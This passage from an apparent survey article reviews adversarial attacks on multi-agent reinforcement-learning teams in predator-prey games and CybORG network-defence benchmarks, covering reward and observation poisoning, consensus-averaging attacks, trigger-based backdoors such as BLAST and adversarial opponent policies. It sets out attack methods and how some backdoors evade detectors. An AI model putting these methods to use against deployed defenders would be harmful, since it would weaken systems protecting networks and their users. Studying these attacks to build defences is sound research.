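# Adversarial attacks on learned multi-agent policies in cyber defence and predator-prey simulations

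## Learned teams, the two test settings and the attacker's entry points

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared world. Its best-known successes are in games such as StarCraft II, and researchers have proposed it for drone swarms, cooperating robot arms and the defence of computer networks. These agents usually rely on neural networks, and a change to a network's input too small for a person to notice can completely alter its output. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a trained system fail by exploiting this weakness or any other gap in what it has learned. An attacker has more opportunities against a team than against a single agent, because teammates depend on one another's actions and messages.

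Two simulated settings are enough to show how such attacks work. In the pursuit game, a group of predators chases prey. In network defence, a group of software defenders tries to keep an intruder from spreading through an organisation's computers.

### How a team learns to act

At each time step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete run of the simulation), and training adjusts the network's weights to raise it. Many algorithms count later rewards slightly less and maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because only the reward guides learning, the policy is likely to neglect anything the designer leaves out of it.

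A member of a team rarely observes the whole situation. The standard model for this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that *ACM Computing Surveys* later published in revised form, write it as a tuple of seven parts, (I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Ωᵢ}, O, R). For a pursuit game the parts read as follows:

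- I is the set of agents, for example three predators.
- S is the set of states: the position and speed of every predator, and of the prey.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, such as a push in one of four directions.
- T gives the next state, with some randomness, from the present state and the actions of all the agents together.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O is the rule that determines which observations the agents do receive.
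- R is the reward, one number that every member of the team gets.

Much of the difficulty comes from rewarding all the agents together. A predator that blocks an escape route achieves nothing unless a teammate closes in from the other side. Both receive the same reward, so the reward alone does not show which of them earned it.

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. A single central controller avoids this problem, but it needs a reliable link to every agent, and the number of joint actions grows very quickly with team size. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in the simulator, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, for instance through a critic,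 a second network that estimates how well the whole team is doing. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only its own observations and any messages it receives. QMIX, MADDPG and MAPPO, three algorithms common in this literature, all work this way.

This arrangement helps an attacker because, unless the designer adds a check, nothing at run time compares an agent's observation with the true state, so a false observation feeds directly into the agent's decision. In many teams, all members also share one set of weights. Standen and colleagues suspected in their 2023 survey that such uniform teams would be easier to attack than mixed ones, but nobody had yet compared them.

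All agents in a Dec-POMDP share the same reward. The survey points out that the model therefore cannot represent any of the attacks it covers, although some papers on attacks use it anyway. The natural replacement is the partially observable stochastic game, which has the same parts except that each agent i has its own reward Rᵢ. In a zero-sum game, the rewards of the two sides are exact opposites. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack on pursuit teams, starts from a zero-sum game of this kind. The victim is the trained team under attack, and the adversary is whoever tries to lower its return. The paper proves that if the victim's policy stays fixed, the course of the game depends only on what the adversary does. The victim becomes part of the environment, and the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

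Fixed policies are a realistic assumption. Manufacturers of robots or drones have good reason to freeze the weights before delivery, because a machine that keeps exploring may crash. Ma and colleagues note that months or years may pass between updates, and that a weakness found in one copy threatens every customer who runs the same policy.

### Pursuit games

Predator-prey games come in a continuous form and a grid form. OpenAI released the best-known continuous version in a set of small multi-agent environments. The agents are discs that accelerate across a flat field with a few obstacles. The prey is faster than the predators, so simply chasing it usually fails, and the team has to learn to cut it off and corner it. The predators gain reward whenever one of them touches the prey, and the prey loses reward for each touch and for leaving the field. The prey also learns in some experiments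 and follows a script in others. World Communication, a richer game from the same set, adds food for the prey, forests to hide in and a lead predator that can send messages to the others. Ma and colleagues tested their attack in both games.

Grid versions replace the field with squares and have rules that require cooperation. In Pursuit, an environment in the PettingZoo library, pursuers must surround an evader to remove it, and each sees only a small window of squares around itself. Other versions count a catch only when two predators reach the prey together, and some penalise a predator that tries alone. Because this penalty makes cooperation risky, a predator should commit only if it expects its partner to commit too, and an adversary can benefit by undermining that expectation.

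In all these versions, the team members learn where to go relative to each other without being programmed to encircle. Researchers score the team by its return, the number of catches per episode or the share of episodes in which it achieves its goal. These measures are crude, but they closely match what a person watching the chase would call success. In network defence, the measures match a person's judgement of success much less closely.

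### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

The Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG) is an open-source simulator in which programs attack and defend an imaginary network. It is used in the CAGE challenges, public contests run by TTCP, a research partnership of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the official repository of the latest contest, dates the first three to August 2021, April 2022 and September 2022. Defenders are conventionally called blue agents, attackers red agents and ordinary users green agents.

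CAGE 2 is the version with a single defender. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes its network of 13 hosts in three subnets: five user machines; three enterprise servers and an isolated host for the defender; and four operational machines. Firewalls force the red agent to move from the user subnet through the enterprise subnet to reach the operational target. The blue agent observes 52 bits, four for each host. It has six kinds of action (sleep, monitor, analyse, remove, restore and place a decoy), or 145 actions when each combination of type and target is counted separately. The challenge includes two rule-based attackers. One, "b-line", has some prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest path to the operational target.

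Even a benchmark this small can be misleading. *CybORG++* (2024), a repair of the CAGE 2 code, lists blue actions that did not work as intended, a reward that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered, and red intrusions that never appeared in the defender's observations. Bates and colleagues used a corrected implementation and still found a problem with the scoring, caused by dividing time into steps. If a red agent compromises a host and a blue agent cleans it within the same step, neither the observation nor the reward at the end of the step shows that anything happened. They therefore count the compromised hosts both during the step and at its end, and use the larger number. In their example, three hosts are compromised and one recovers within the step, so the usual score counts two compromised hosts while theirs counts three.

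CAGE 3 moved to a network of drones, and CAGE 4 returned to an enterprise network, this time with a team of five blue agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes a network with four segments. Two are deployed networks, each with a restricted and an operational zone, and each of those four zones has its own blue agent. The fifth agent defends the whole headquarters network, which has public, administrative and office zones. It has more than 200 possible actions, while each of the other agents has more than 80. The last segment, a contractor's network, is undefended, and the red side always keeps a foothold there, so the defenders can never remove it entirely. They can clear their own zones, but a new red agent may appear whenever a green user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised service. Each zone can hold at most one red agent, though that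 agent may occupy several hosts.

The rules also change during an episode. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) lists three phases, one of planning and two of active missions, with different limits on which zones may communicate. During a mission, particular operational zones become isolated. The blue agents may need to block a connection that they should have allowed in the previous phase, but blocking too much hurts the green users whose work the team protects.

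CAGE 4 comes with scripted attackers. The usual one is FiniteStateRedAgent, called the stock attacker here. It records its progress on each host (known, scanned, user access or full control) and draws its next action from a table of fixed probabilities. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, includes that table. In a subnet it has yet to explore, the stock attacker splits its choices on a known host equally between discovering further hosts and scanning that one. Once it has scanned a host, it tries to exploit it half the time, and once it has user access, it attempts full control half the time. With full control, it chooses Impact, the simulator's name for disrupting operations, a quarter of the time and degrades the host's services another quarter. After exploring the subnet, it stops discovering hosts and advances faster. The table is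 the same for every defender, so a learned defender can adapt very closely to the stock attacker's habits without the attacker adapting in return.

The reward in CAGE 4 consists of penalties for work that green users lose, services they cannot reach, each Impact the red side completes and blue Restore actions, though the README's reward tables omit the Restore penalty. Returns are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. Over 100 episodes of 500 steps, Rice and colleagues measured a mean return of −191.34 for KEEP, a defence team whose policy works on a graph of the network, and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical team in which expert rules choose among learned sub-policies. Both figures are close to the published ones. Many later comparisons and attacks use these teams because they are the two CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained weights.

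### Why researchers use both settings

Network defence is the intended application. DST Group, the Australian defence science agency, presents CAGE 4 as a step towards practical demonstrations of autonomous cyber operations. A defender makes many mistakes while it learns, and no organisation could let it make them on a live network, so it has to be trained in a simulator. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, notes that CybORG also has an emulation on rented cloud machines for checking trained agents, but its code is closed. In 2026 Rice and colleagues still knew of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning. Companies that automate their responses use playbooks, which are fixed procedures that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears.

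A pursuit simulation has only a handful of agents, so failures are easy to see. Replaying the episode shows which predator left the gap. Ma and colleagues compared the activity inside the victims' networks when they faced a normal opponent and when they faced an attack, and found clear differences. Tracing a failure in CAGE 4 is harder because it can involve five agents, hundreds of actions and a user who happened to open a malicious email.

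A successful attack in a pursuit game should be read more as a reason to try the same attack on a network defender than as a prediction of the result. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), a study of attacks on messages, names cyber security as an application, but its experiments use navigation, predator-prey and traffic games. This is despite Maxwell Standen also being an author of both CybORG and the 2023 survey. One reason for caution is that all the attacks on observations in the survey altered continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a pixel, which an attacker can shift by a tiny amount. A defender's observation may consist of bits, which can only be flipped or left alone, and it was unclear in the survey how well the known methods would work on such input.

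### Where an attacker can get in

The survey sorts attacks by method, by what the adversary knows and by its goal. The goal can be simple disruption, a particular wrong action, a particular state of the world, or a low return for the victim. Most research on teams studies attacks that aim for a low return.

An adversary's options depend on how much it knows about the victim. With white-box access, it has the victim's network weights, so it can calculate how each number in the input affects the choice of action and push the most influential ones in the harmful direction. With black-box access, it lacks the weights and has to learn from the victim's behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' attack, the adversary can play against the victim and knows how many agents the victim has, but it observes only part of the game and cannot tamper with the environment. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative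 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts the adversary further, to collecting and altering the observations of deployed agents. A few attacks in the survey use no information about the victim.

In their 2026 work on messages, Standen and colleagues deliberately gave the adversary white-box access to find the worst case. If a team survives such an attack, the result is reassuring only about that attack. If the team fails, the practical danger still depends on whether anyone could obtain its weights. A successful black-box attack is more worrying because an outsider might be able to carry it out.

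Any attack would succeed if the adversary could change everything all the time, so the limits belong to the definition. The 2023 survey gives them a compact form for observations. At state s, agent i receives

o′ᵢ = vᵢ(oᵢ, Δᵢ, Σᵢ(s)) if Θᵢ(s) ≤ α, and otherwise the true observation oᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the function that makes the perturbation, a deliberately chosen change to the input. Δᵢ is the largest change it may make to any one element, and Σᵢ picks out the elements it may change. Θᵢ, called the tempo, and the threshold α together determine whether the adversary attacks at a given moment. The 2026 study of messages uses the same scheme and adds k, the number of messages altered per step. Small values make an attack harder to notice. Results are hard to compare because two studies of the same attack may set these values very differently.

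The survey covers only attacks on trained teams, but an adversary can also interfere earlier. A 2022 tutorial from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, describes how an adversary can poison a dataset from which several agents will learn. The adversary changes the recorded rewards as little as possible to make the behaviour it wants from each agent look like that agent's best choice, whatever the others do. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines an adversary that alters actions and rewards while the agents are still learning. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) had already examined attacks on the training of a network defender.

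The table puts these entry points side by side. Examples without a named work are illustrations of the attack model.

| What the adversary touches | What it knows | When it acts | Its limits | Example in pursuit | Example in network defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Anything from partial observations to the full dataset | Before the team goes into use | Cost or number of altered records | Altered rewards in a record of past chases | False observations while a defender learns |
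| Opponent's actions | Often black-box: it can play against the victim | Throughout the episode, usually after practice against the frozen victim | Only moves that the rules allow | One side of the chase learns to defeat the other (Ma and colleagues) | Wrecker, a rewritten stock attacker that concentrates on Impact (Rice and colleagues) |
| A teammate's actions | Anything from nothing to white-box | At chosen steps, or always | Number of teammates it controls | One predator leaves its side of the circle open | One of the five blue agents restores healthy machines |
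| Observations | White-box or black-box | At chosen steps | Size, scope and tempo of the change | A predator receives a false position for the prey | Flipped bits hide a compromised host |
| Messages | White-box or black-box | When agents communicate | Size of the change, number of messages, tempo | Altered messages to one agent (Standen and colleagues) | A false all-clear from a neighbouring zone |
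| Shared resources | Possibly no more than which resource the team needs | While the team depends on the resource | Capacity of the resource, and the adversary's share of it | An outsider blocks the only passage between two obstacles | Junk traffic fills the links between drones |

The rows do not exactly match the survey's categories. The survey uses "action perturbation" to mean that the adversary overrides an agent's chosen action, and a compromised teammate is the case in which this happens to one member of a team. The survey separates altering a trusted sender's message from sending one's own false message because the two call for different defences. Its "natural adversarial example" covers any attack that uses ordinary moves to lead the victim into a situation it handles badly. This includes both an opponent trained against one particular victim and an outsider that uses up a shared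 resource. They have separate rows because the opponent has to meet the victim in play, whereas the outsider may never come near it.

Standen and colleagues also ranked the entry points in the survey. They thought attacks by ordinary moves were the most feasible, since the adversary needs only to take part, but also the hardest to find and the least effective. They expected direct access to observations or messages to do more damage. This ranking was a judgement rather than a measurement. Of the 57 papers in their final set, two altered messages between agents and two sent malicious ones, and the survey called for research comparing the impact of the different routes. The ranking also describes an average victim. How much an opponent can gain by ordinary moves depends on the victim's exploitability, which is how much more the opponent can win against the victim's fixed policy than against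 equilibrium play. None of the training methods described above guarantees that this will be small.

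## Attacks on training since 2018

An adversary can interfere with training to put a weakness in the policy, rather than search for one in the finished policy. Researchers call this poisoning. Early work on poisoning in network defence dealt with a single learner. Later work on teams showed that one corrupted learner can mislead the others.

### A network defender trained on false readings

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained one agent to defend an emulated network of 32 nodes and 48 links. In a software-defined network, a central controller monitors and reconfigures all the switches, so a single program can run the whole defence. The agent observed 80 bits, one for each node (clean or compromised) and one for each link (on or off). An intruder started with three compromised nodes and spread by fixed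 rules towards a critical server. At each step the agent could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. Its reward depended mainly on keeping the server safe and connected to as many clean nodes as possible.

The group trained one agent with DDQN, which estimates the return each action will bring, and another with A3C, which learns a policy directly. Without interference, both agents saved the server, with the DDQN agent preserving 21 nodes and the A3C agent 20.

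One attack reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards. From each batch of experience, the attacker chose the rewards whose reversal would most increase the agent's training error. This delayed learning, sometimes by a lot, but the agent still eventually found the best actions.

Another attack falsified the agent's observations. After each step, the attacker reported one clean node as compromised and one compromised node as clean. The attacker tried every node in turn and kept the pair of false readings that most reduced the return the agent would estimate, from the falsified observation, for the action it currently rated best in the true new state. When the attacker had access to the agent's weights and could falsify any node, the attack cut the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

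These results do not show that false rewards are less dangerous than false observations, because the reward attacker could alter at most one experience in twenty, while the observation attacker could alter all of them. When Han and colleagues limited the observation attacker to falsifying two particular nodes in each direction, the agents still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. An attacker without access to the agents' weights did almost as well by training its own agent and using it to choose the false readings. Poisoning only the first three steps of each episode also worked, but those steps cover most of a good defence in this network, since the DDQN agent's best response was to isolate four nodes one after another.

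As a countermeasure, the group raised each positive reward by 5% unless the agent had chosen the action at random. They wanted to support good actions that the false readings were making less attractive. The change helped in the one setting they tested, and they called the result preliminary.

A year later, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, the group dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the whole network. The new network had 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender saw all of it, while the attacker saw either 34 nodes or 51. The defender received −1 if it lost the server or chose an invalid action, and otherwise

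r = 1 − α(U/N)βᵗ − C·r_c·βᵗ − M.

Here U is how many of the N nodes the server cannot reach, C is the number of newly compromised nodes, r_c is the penalty for each of them, and M is the penalty if the server moves. The constants α and β are at least 1, so delay can increase the penalties but never reduce them. Without poisoning, the best defence preserved 92 nodes in the first setup and 82 in the second.

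The attacker trained a substitute agent on the part of the network it could see and used that agent to choose the false readings. The attack worked against both algorithms, and generally worked better when the attacker could see more nodes. In the attack's strongest form, the server was compromised in almost every run. The design favoured the attacker in one respect, because the researchers decided which nodes it could falsify by first running the attack without limits and taking the nodes it chose most often. A real intruder would need some way to run such trials.

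The countermeasure from 2018 did not work well here, so the group replaced it with a method they call inversion. The defender assumes that someone has altered its observation and looks for the change δ′ that maximises Q(s′ + δ + δ′, a′). Against the strongest attack, inversion reduced how often the server fell, to less than 30% of runs on average. It worked even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings. It also did little harm when there was no attack, although a rule that favours reassuring readings could in principle erase real alarms. The main drawback was the time it took, because the defender had to test every node at every step. The attacker in these experiments did not adapt to the defence.

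### One learner that misleads its neighbours

In a team, poison can spread if the agents exchange what they have learned. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied agents that train without a central controller. Each agent has a private reward, and together they try to maximise the team's average. Since no agent sees the others' rewards, each keeps its own estimate of the average reward and of the long-term value of each state. At every step it updates the parameters of these estimates from its own experience, sends them to its neighbours and then replaces them with a weighted average:

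vᵢ ← Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ṽⱼ.

Here ṽⱼ denotes the parameters agent j has just sent, and cᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives them. Repeated averaging spreads information about every agent's reward through the network without revealing the rewards themselves.

The attacker is a team member that sends its parameters as usual but skips the averaging. This is enough to move the other agents' parameters toward its own. For example, suppose two agents hold the numbers 0 and 10, and both keep moving to the average. They settle at 5. If the second agent never moves, the first goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and approaches 10.

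Figura and colleagues proved that all the agents' learned value estimates come to reflect the attacker's reward alone, and that their policies settle at a local optimum of the attacker's objective. The attacker can invent this reward. The proof assumes a single attacker, estimates that are linear in fixed features, and a communication network that is connected on average.

They then tried the attack with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five agents on a 6 × 6 grid each had to reach their own square without colliding. After 200 training episodes, a team without an attacker reached all five squares, while in a team with an attacker, only the attacker reached its square.

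The result depends on the averaging step, so it does not carry over directly to QMIX and MAPPO, which train a team centrally and have no such step. It matters more when different organisations train defenders together while keeping their data private. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) aimed to design a version of consensus-based training in which the honest agents still learn near-optimal policies. It notes that the attacker not only sends false parameters but also acts in the shared environment, which is harder to guard against when agents do not know one another's policies.

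### What it costs to steer a whole team

An attacker can also corrupt training from outside the team. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai place the attacker between the agents and their environment. It sees every state, action and reward, and can replace an action before it reaches the environment or a reward before it reaches the agent. It aims to make the agents learn a target policy of its choice.

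If training lasts T steps, the attack counts as efficient and successful when two quantities grow more slowly than T: the number of replaced actions plus the total change to the rewards, and the number of times an agent departs from the target policy. As training gets longer, the attacker then has to intervene in a smaller share of the steps, and the agents depart from the target policy in a smaller share.

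In some games, an attacker cannot achieve this by changing actions alone. Liu and Lai prove it with a one-step game for two agents. Each receives 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect, and the attacker wants both to defect. Replacing actions only swaps one of these outcomes for another, so the attacker cannot make any choice yield less than 0.1. It must therefore make joint defection yield more than 0.1 by sometimes replacing the agents' actions even when both defect. It has to keep doing so throughout training, so the number of replacements grows in proportion to T.

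An attack that changes only rewards is similarly limited if the false rewards must stay within the normal range of 0 to 1. In the second example, joint defection usually leads to a state where defecting pays 0.1, while the alternatives usually lead to one where it pays 0.9. To make the first defection attractive, the attacker has to raise its reward from 0.2 to at least 0.48 every time the agents comply. Rewards outside the normal range would avoid this limit but would be easy to detect.

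Changing both works because the attacker can leave obedient agents alone. Whenever an agent chooses something other than the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and gives that agent a reward of 0. Disobedience no longer affects what happens next, and it always pays less than obedience. The target policy becomes the only equilibrium, so agents that learn well come to follow it and the attacker has less and less to do. For m agents, Liu and Lai show that

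expected cost ≤ 2m·R(T)/R_min.

R_min, which must be above zero, is the smallest average reward any agent gets for a target action. R(T) is a bound on each agent's regret, the return it loses compared with the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If regret grows with the square root of T, a hundred times as much training raises the bound on the attacker's cost only tenfold. The bound is also lower when the learner has lower regret.

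An attacker that does not know which policy suits it best must first explore, overriding the agents as it does. For one learning algorithm, Liu and Lai show that the total amount of interference grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3, so eight times as many episodes require about four times as much interference. Simulations with two agents, and with three robots collecting cans, agreed with the theory. These games have few states, and every agent sees the full state. CAGE 4 has neither property, so the bounds do not apply to it directly.

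*Model and Method* also argues for studying attacks during training, because tests on finished teams may exaggerate the damage when the agents have had no chance to adapt. Its attack corrupts some of the actions that agents sample while learning, within a limited budget meant to keep the attack hard to notice.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the policy to behave normally until it observes a particular signal, called the trigger, and then to fail. The normal behaviour matters because a poisoned team that always plays badly will probably never be used.

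Early backdoors in reinforcement learning required the attacker to alter the victim's observations, for example by adding a patch to an image. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) extended backdoors to competitive games with several agents, where an opponent's actions can act as the trigger. Later attacks targeted cooperative teams. MARNet, published in 2023, puts a backdoor in every team member, and all of them perform a harmful action as soon as they see the trigger, according to *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The attack introduced in *BLAST* puts the backdoor in only one member.

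The BLAST attacker takes a trained team and retrains one agent while keeping the others frozen. The retrained agent misbehaves after a trigger, which is a short sequence of moves by a unit that the attacker controls. In Pursuit, an evader near the retrained pursuer moves west, south, east and north, and the pursuer then misbehaves for a set period. A trigger spread over several steps is harder to spot than a fixed visual mark, and the agent can recognise it because its network keeps a memory of past observations.

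During that period, the chosen agent trains on a false reward with two parts:

r = (1 − λ)·r_FS + λ·r_AD.

The first part, r_FS, rises as the teammates' next observations come closer to those recorded at the team's worst moment. The second, r_AD, counts the teammates whose next action changes because of the chosen agent's action. To measure this, the attacker runs a step with the agent's normal action, returns the simulator to the earlier state and repeats the step with the harmful action.

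Most of the tests used StarCraft battles. The success rate in the table is the fall in the win rate after the trigger, relative to an untampered team. VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, adds up the agents' individual value estimates.

| Environment | Team size | Agents with backdoor | Poisoned episodes | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8m | 8 | 1 | 5% | 96.7% | 95.1% | 81.1% |
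| StarCraft, 3m | 3 | 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 86.5% |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 5 | 1 | 2% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| Pursuit | 8 | 1 | 5% | Reward curves only | Reward curves only | No result given |

On the 8m map, the untampered VDN team won 95.6% of its battles. The team with the backdoor won 93.7% without the trigger and 3.1% with it, so an owner who tested it only in normal play would notice little wrong. Replays show the chosen agent leaving the fight but staying in its teammates' view. Some teammates move to bad positions in response, and the enemy destroys the rest.

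The 8m map is a better test of this influence than 3m, where losing one fighter out of three could decide a battle by itself. On 8m, drawing teammates towards failure (r_FS) evidently mattered much more than simply changing what they do (r_AD). Training on r_FS alone gave a success rate of 84.4%, r_AD alone gave 16.4%, and equal weights gave 96.7%.

The evidence from Pursuit is more limited. The team's reward fell in episodes with the trigger and returned to its previous level in episodes without it. In one replay, the remaining pursuers caught fewer evaders during the attack and were slow to recover afterwards. Without a success rate, it is hard to tell how badly the team failed.

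Fang and colleagues also tested three existing defences against BLAST, their own attack. Two look for unusual activity inside the network, and neither could separate poisoned from clean samples. The third, BIRD, reconstructs a likely trigger and checks whether the reward drops sharply while it is present. It detected two of nine StarCraft models, because BLAST delays the harm until the trigger is over. They left out at least one defence they knew of, a 2024 classifier by Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis that looks for triggers in an agent's neural activity. Fang and colleagues suggest searching for anomalies across whole sequences of observations, but did not build such a detector.

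### Who could alter a defender's training

How realistic these attacks are for network defence depends first on whether the defender keeps learning after deployment. Han and colleagues assumed that it does, in which case an intruder who controls a few machines might falsify their status reports and so corrupt later training. The CAGE defenders learn in a simulator. If their weights are then frozen, an intruder in the live network cannot poison their training. The intruder can still deceive a defender from moment to moment, but this does not change its policy.

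Training in simulation keeps out an intruder, but the people who build the defender have much better access. Fang and colleagues consider two cases: a participant who retrains one agent and returns it to the team, and an outside contractor whom the owner pays to do the training. Both can alter observations and rewards. They would also control the simulator, which makes the repeated steps in BLAST possible, so a dishonest trainer would have everything this attack needs.

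Attackers could also tamper with shared software. Anyone who started from a tampered copy of the public weights of KEEP or H-MARL Expert could inherit a backdoor. An attacker who altered the simulator could do even more, because they would sit between the agents and their environment, like Liu and Lai's attacker. *CybORG++* found bugs in CAGE 2 that had gone unnoticed for some time, and a deliberate change of the same kind might also go unnoticed.

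A backdoor in a network defender would also need a trigger. An intruder could perhaps trigger it through ordinary moves, such as scanning hosts in an unusual order, though Fang and colleagues did not test this. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, also use one agent's actions to trigger a backdoor in another, because they consider it impractical to alter observations freely. They point out that agents with a limited view may not see each other. In CAGE 4, a blue agent that observes only its own zone would miss a trigger elsewhere, so the intruder would have to reach that zone before it could use the backdoor.

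## Opponents trained to beat a fixed policy since 2019

An adversarial policy attack requires only that the attacker can play against the finished victim, without the access to the victim's training that a backdoor needs. The attacker controls an opponent and trains it, using moves that the rules allow, until it learns which ones make this particular victim fail.

### Why a fixed policy can be exploited

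Suppose a team of predators can guard one of two burrows, A or B. The prey runs to a burrow without knowing which one they are guarding, and escapes if it finds no predators there. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. Here, both sides choose between the burrows with equal odds, and the prey escapes half the time. Now suppose training has left the predators guarding A 70% of the time and B 30%. Prey that always runs to B escapes 70% of the time, so the predators' exploitability is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

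The attacker does not have to know about the 70%. It can try both burrows many times and keep the one that works better, because the predators never adjust. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning. As Ma and colleagues later proved for teams, a fixed victim becomes part of the environment. If T gives the next state from the current state s and the actions of the adversary α and the victim ν, whose policy is π_ν, the adversary faces

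T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s).

Even if the adversary knows the rules of the game, it cannot write down T_α without the victim's weights, but it can learn from the results of its own actions.

Developers often train competitive agents by self-play, in which each side practises against current or earlier versions of the other. In the burrow game, this may not remove every weakness that an opponent could find. If the prey chooses between the burrows with equal odds, the predators catch it half the time however they divide their guard, so correcting the 70/30 split would not increase their reward. If the prey reacts to the split and runs to B, the predators follow it there, the prey switches to A, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

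Ma and colleagues point out that self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium within a finite amount of training. They add that even approximating an equilibrium in games with several agents is at least as hard as the "PPAD-complete" problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A CAGE 4 defender that trains only against the stock attacker doesn't even face the changing opponents that self-play provides. Later work on adaptive attackers, such as Trident, addresses this gap.

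### Humanoid robots and Go programs

Gleave and colleagues attacked publicly released policies for simulated robots, each trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. It could sample the victim policy's actions without limit but had no access to the weights, and it received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive if it won.

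In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47% of the episodes, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversary also stayed on the ground and won.

The adversary's wins depended on the runner seeing it, and strange behaviour alone was not enough to produce them. When the researchers replaced the adversary with an opponent that moved at random or did not move, that opponent won less than 1% of the blocking episodes. They then tested a "masked" runner, which always received the same typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. Masking hurt the runner against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but the masked runner won 99% of the time against the adversary.

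The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents. It did even worse when both robots had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's joints controlling fewer of the values the victim observes, 15 with the four-legged body compared with 24 with the humanoid. The comparison is at most weak evidence for this, because a four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance.

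If an adversary can lower the victim's win rate, the victim was not playing an equilibrium policy, and the size of the drop is a lower bound on its exploitability. A failed attack does not show that the victim is unexploitable, since a better adversary may exist. Self-play may end in a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change to its policy, but an adversary that starts from random weights can still find a very different policy that wins.

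These attacks also work in Go, where there are no awkward robot bodies or continuous inputs and both players see the whole board. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained adversarial policies against Go programs stronger than human champions, with a success rate that Ma and colleagues put at over 77%. The adversarial policies had learned to beat one opponent rather than to play Go well, and Ma and colleagues report that they lose to ordinary amateurs.

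The Go attack needed more access to the victim than the attack on the robots, because it relied on copies saved during the victim's training. The adversary first practised against an early copy, moved on to a later one once it won more than 55% of its games, and continued until it could beat the finished program. An attacker would not have these easier opponents if a network defender's owner released only the final weights, or no weights at all.

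### An attack on a team that the attacker can only partly see

In the humanoid and Go experiments, the adversary faced a single victim and could observe the whole game. Ma and colleagues study an attacker that controls the prey in Predator-prey and World Communication. It faces a team of predators and sees only part of the game, while the paper's formal model gives the predators the complete state.

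The researchers hide information from the prey in three ways:

- Under uncertainty, a predator drops out of the prey's observation at random, as it might because of a faulty sensor or an obstacle.
- Under a distance limit, the prey sees only predators within a fixed radius.
- Under a region limit, a particular area hides the agents inside it. In World Communication this is a forest, which appears in a new place at the start of each episode.

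One method is to hold the predators' policies fixed and train a single prey policy on whatever information the prey receives. Ma and colleagues call this Victim-play, after the approach of Gleave's group. They argue that it struggles in this setting because one policy must handle situations that range from seeing every predator to seeing none, so training may fluctuate or settle on a mediocre policy.

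The SUB-PLAY method divides the problem into subgames according to how many predators the prey can see. With N predators, there are N + 1 subgames, one for each number from 0 to N, and each has its own policy and store of experience. For larger teams, the attacker can group the numbers, for example into 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 for eight predators.

The difficulty is that some subgames hardly ever occur. Under uncertainty, if the prey sees each predator with probability μ, independently of the others, the share of time it spends in subgame k is

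OR_k = C(N, k) μᵏ(1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

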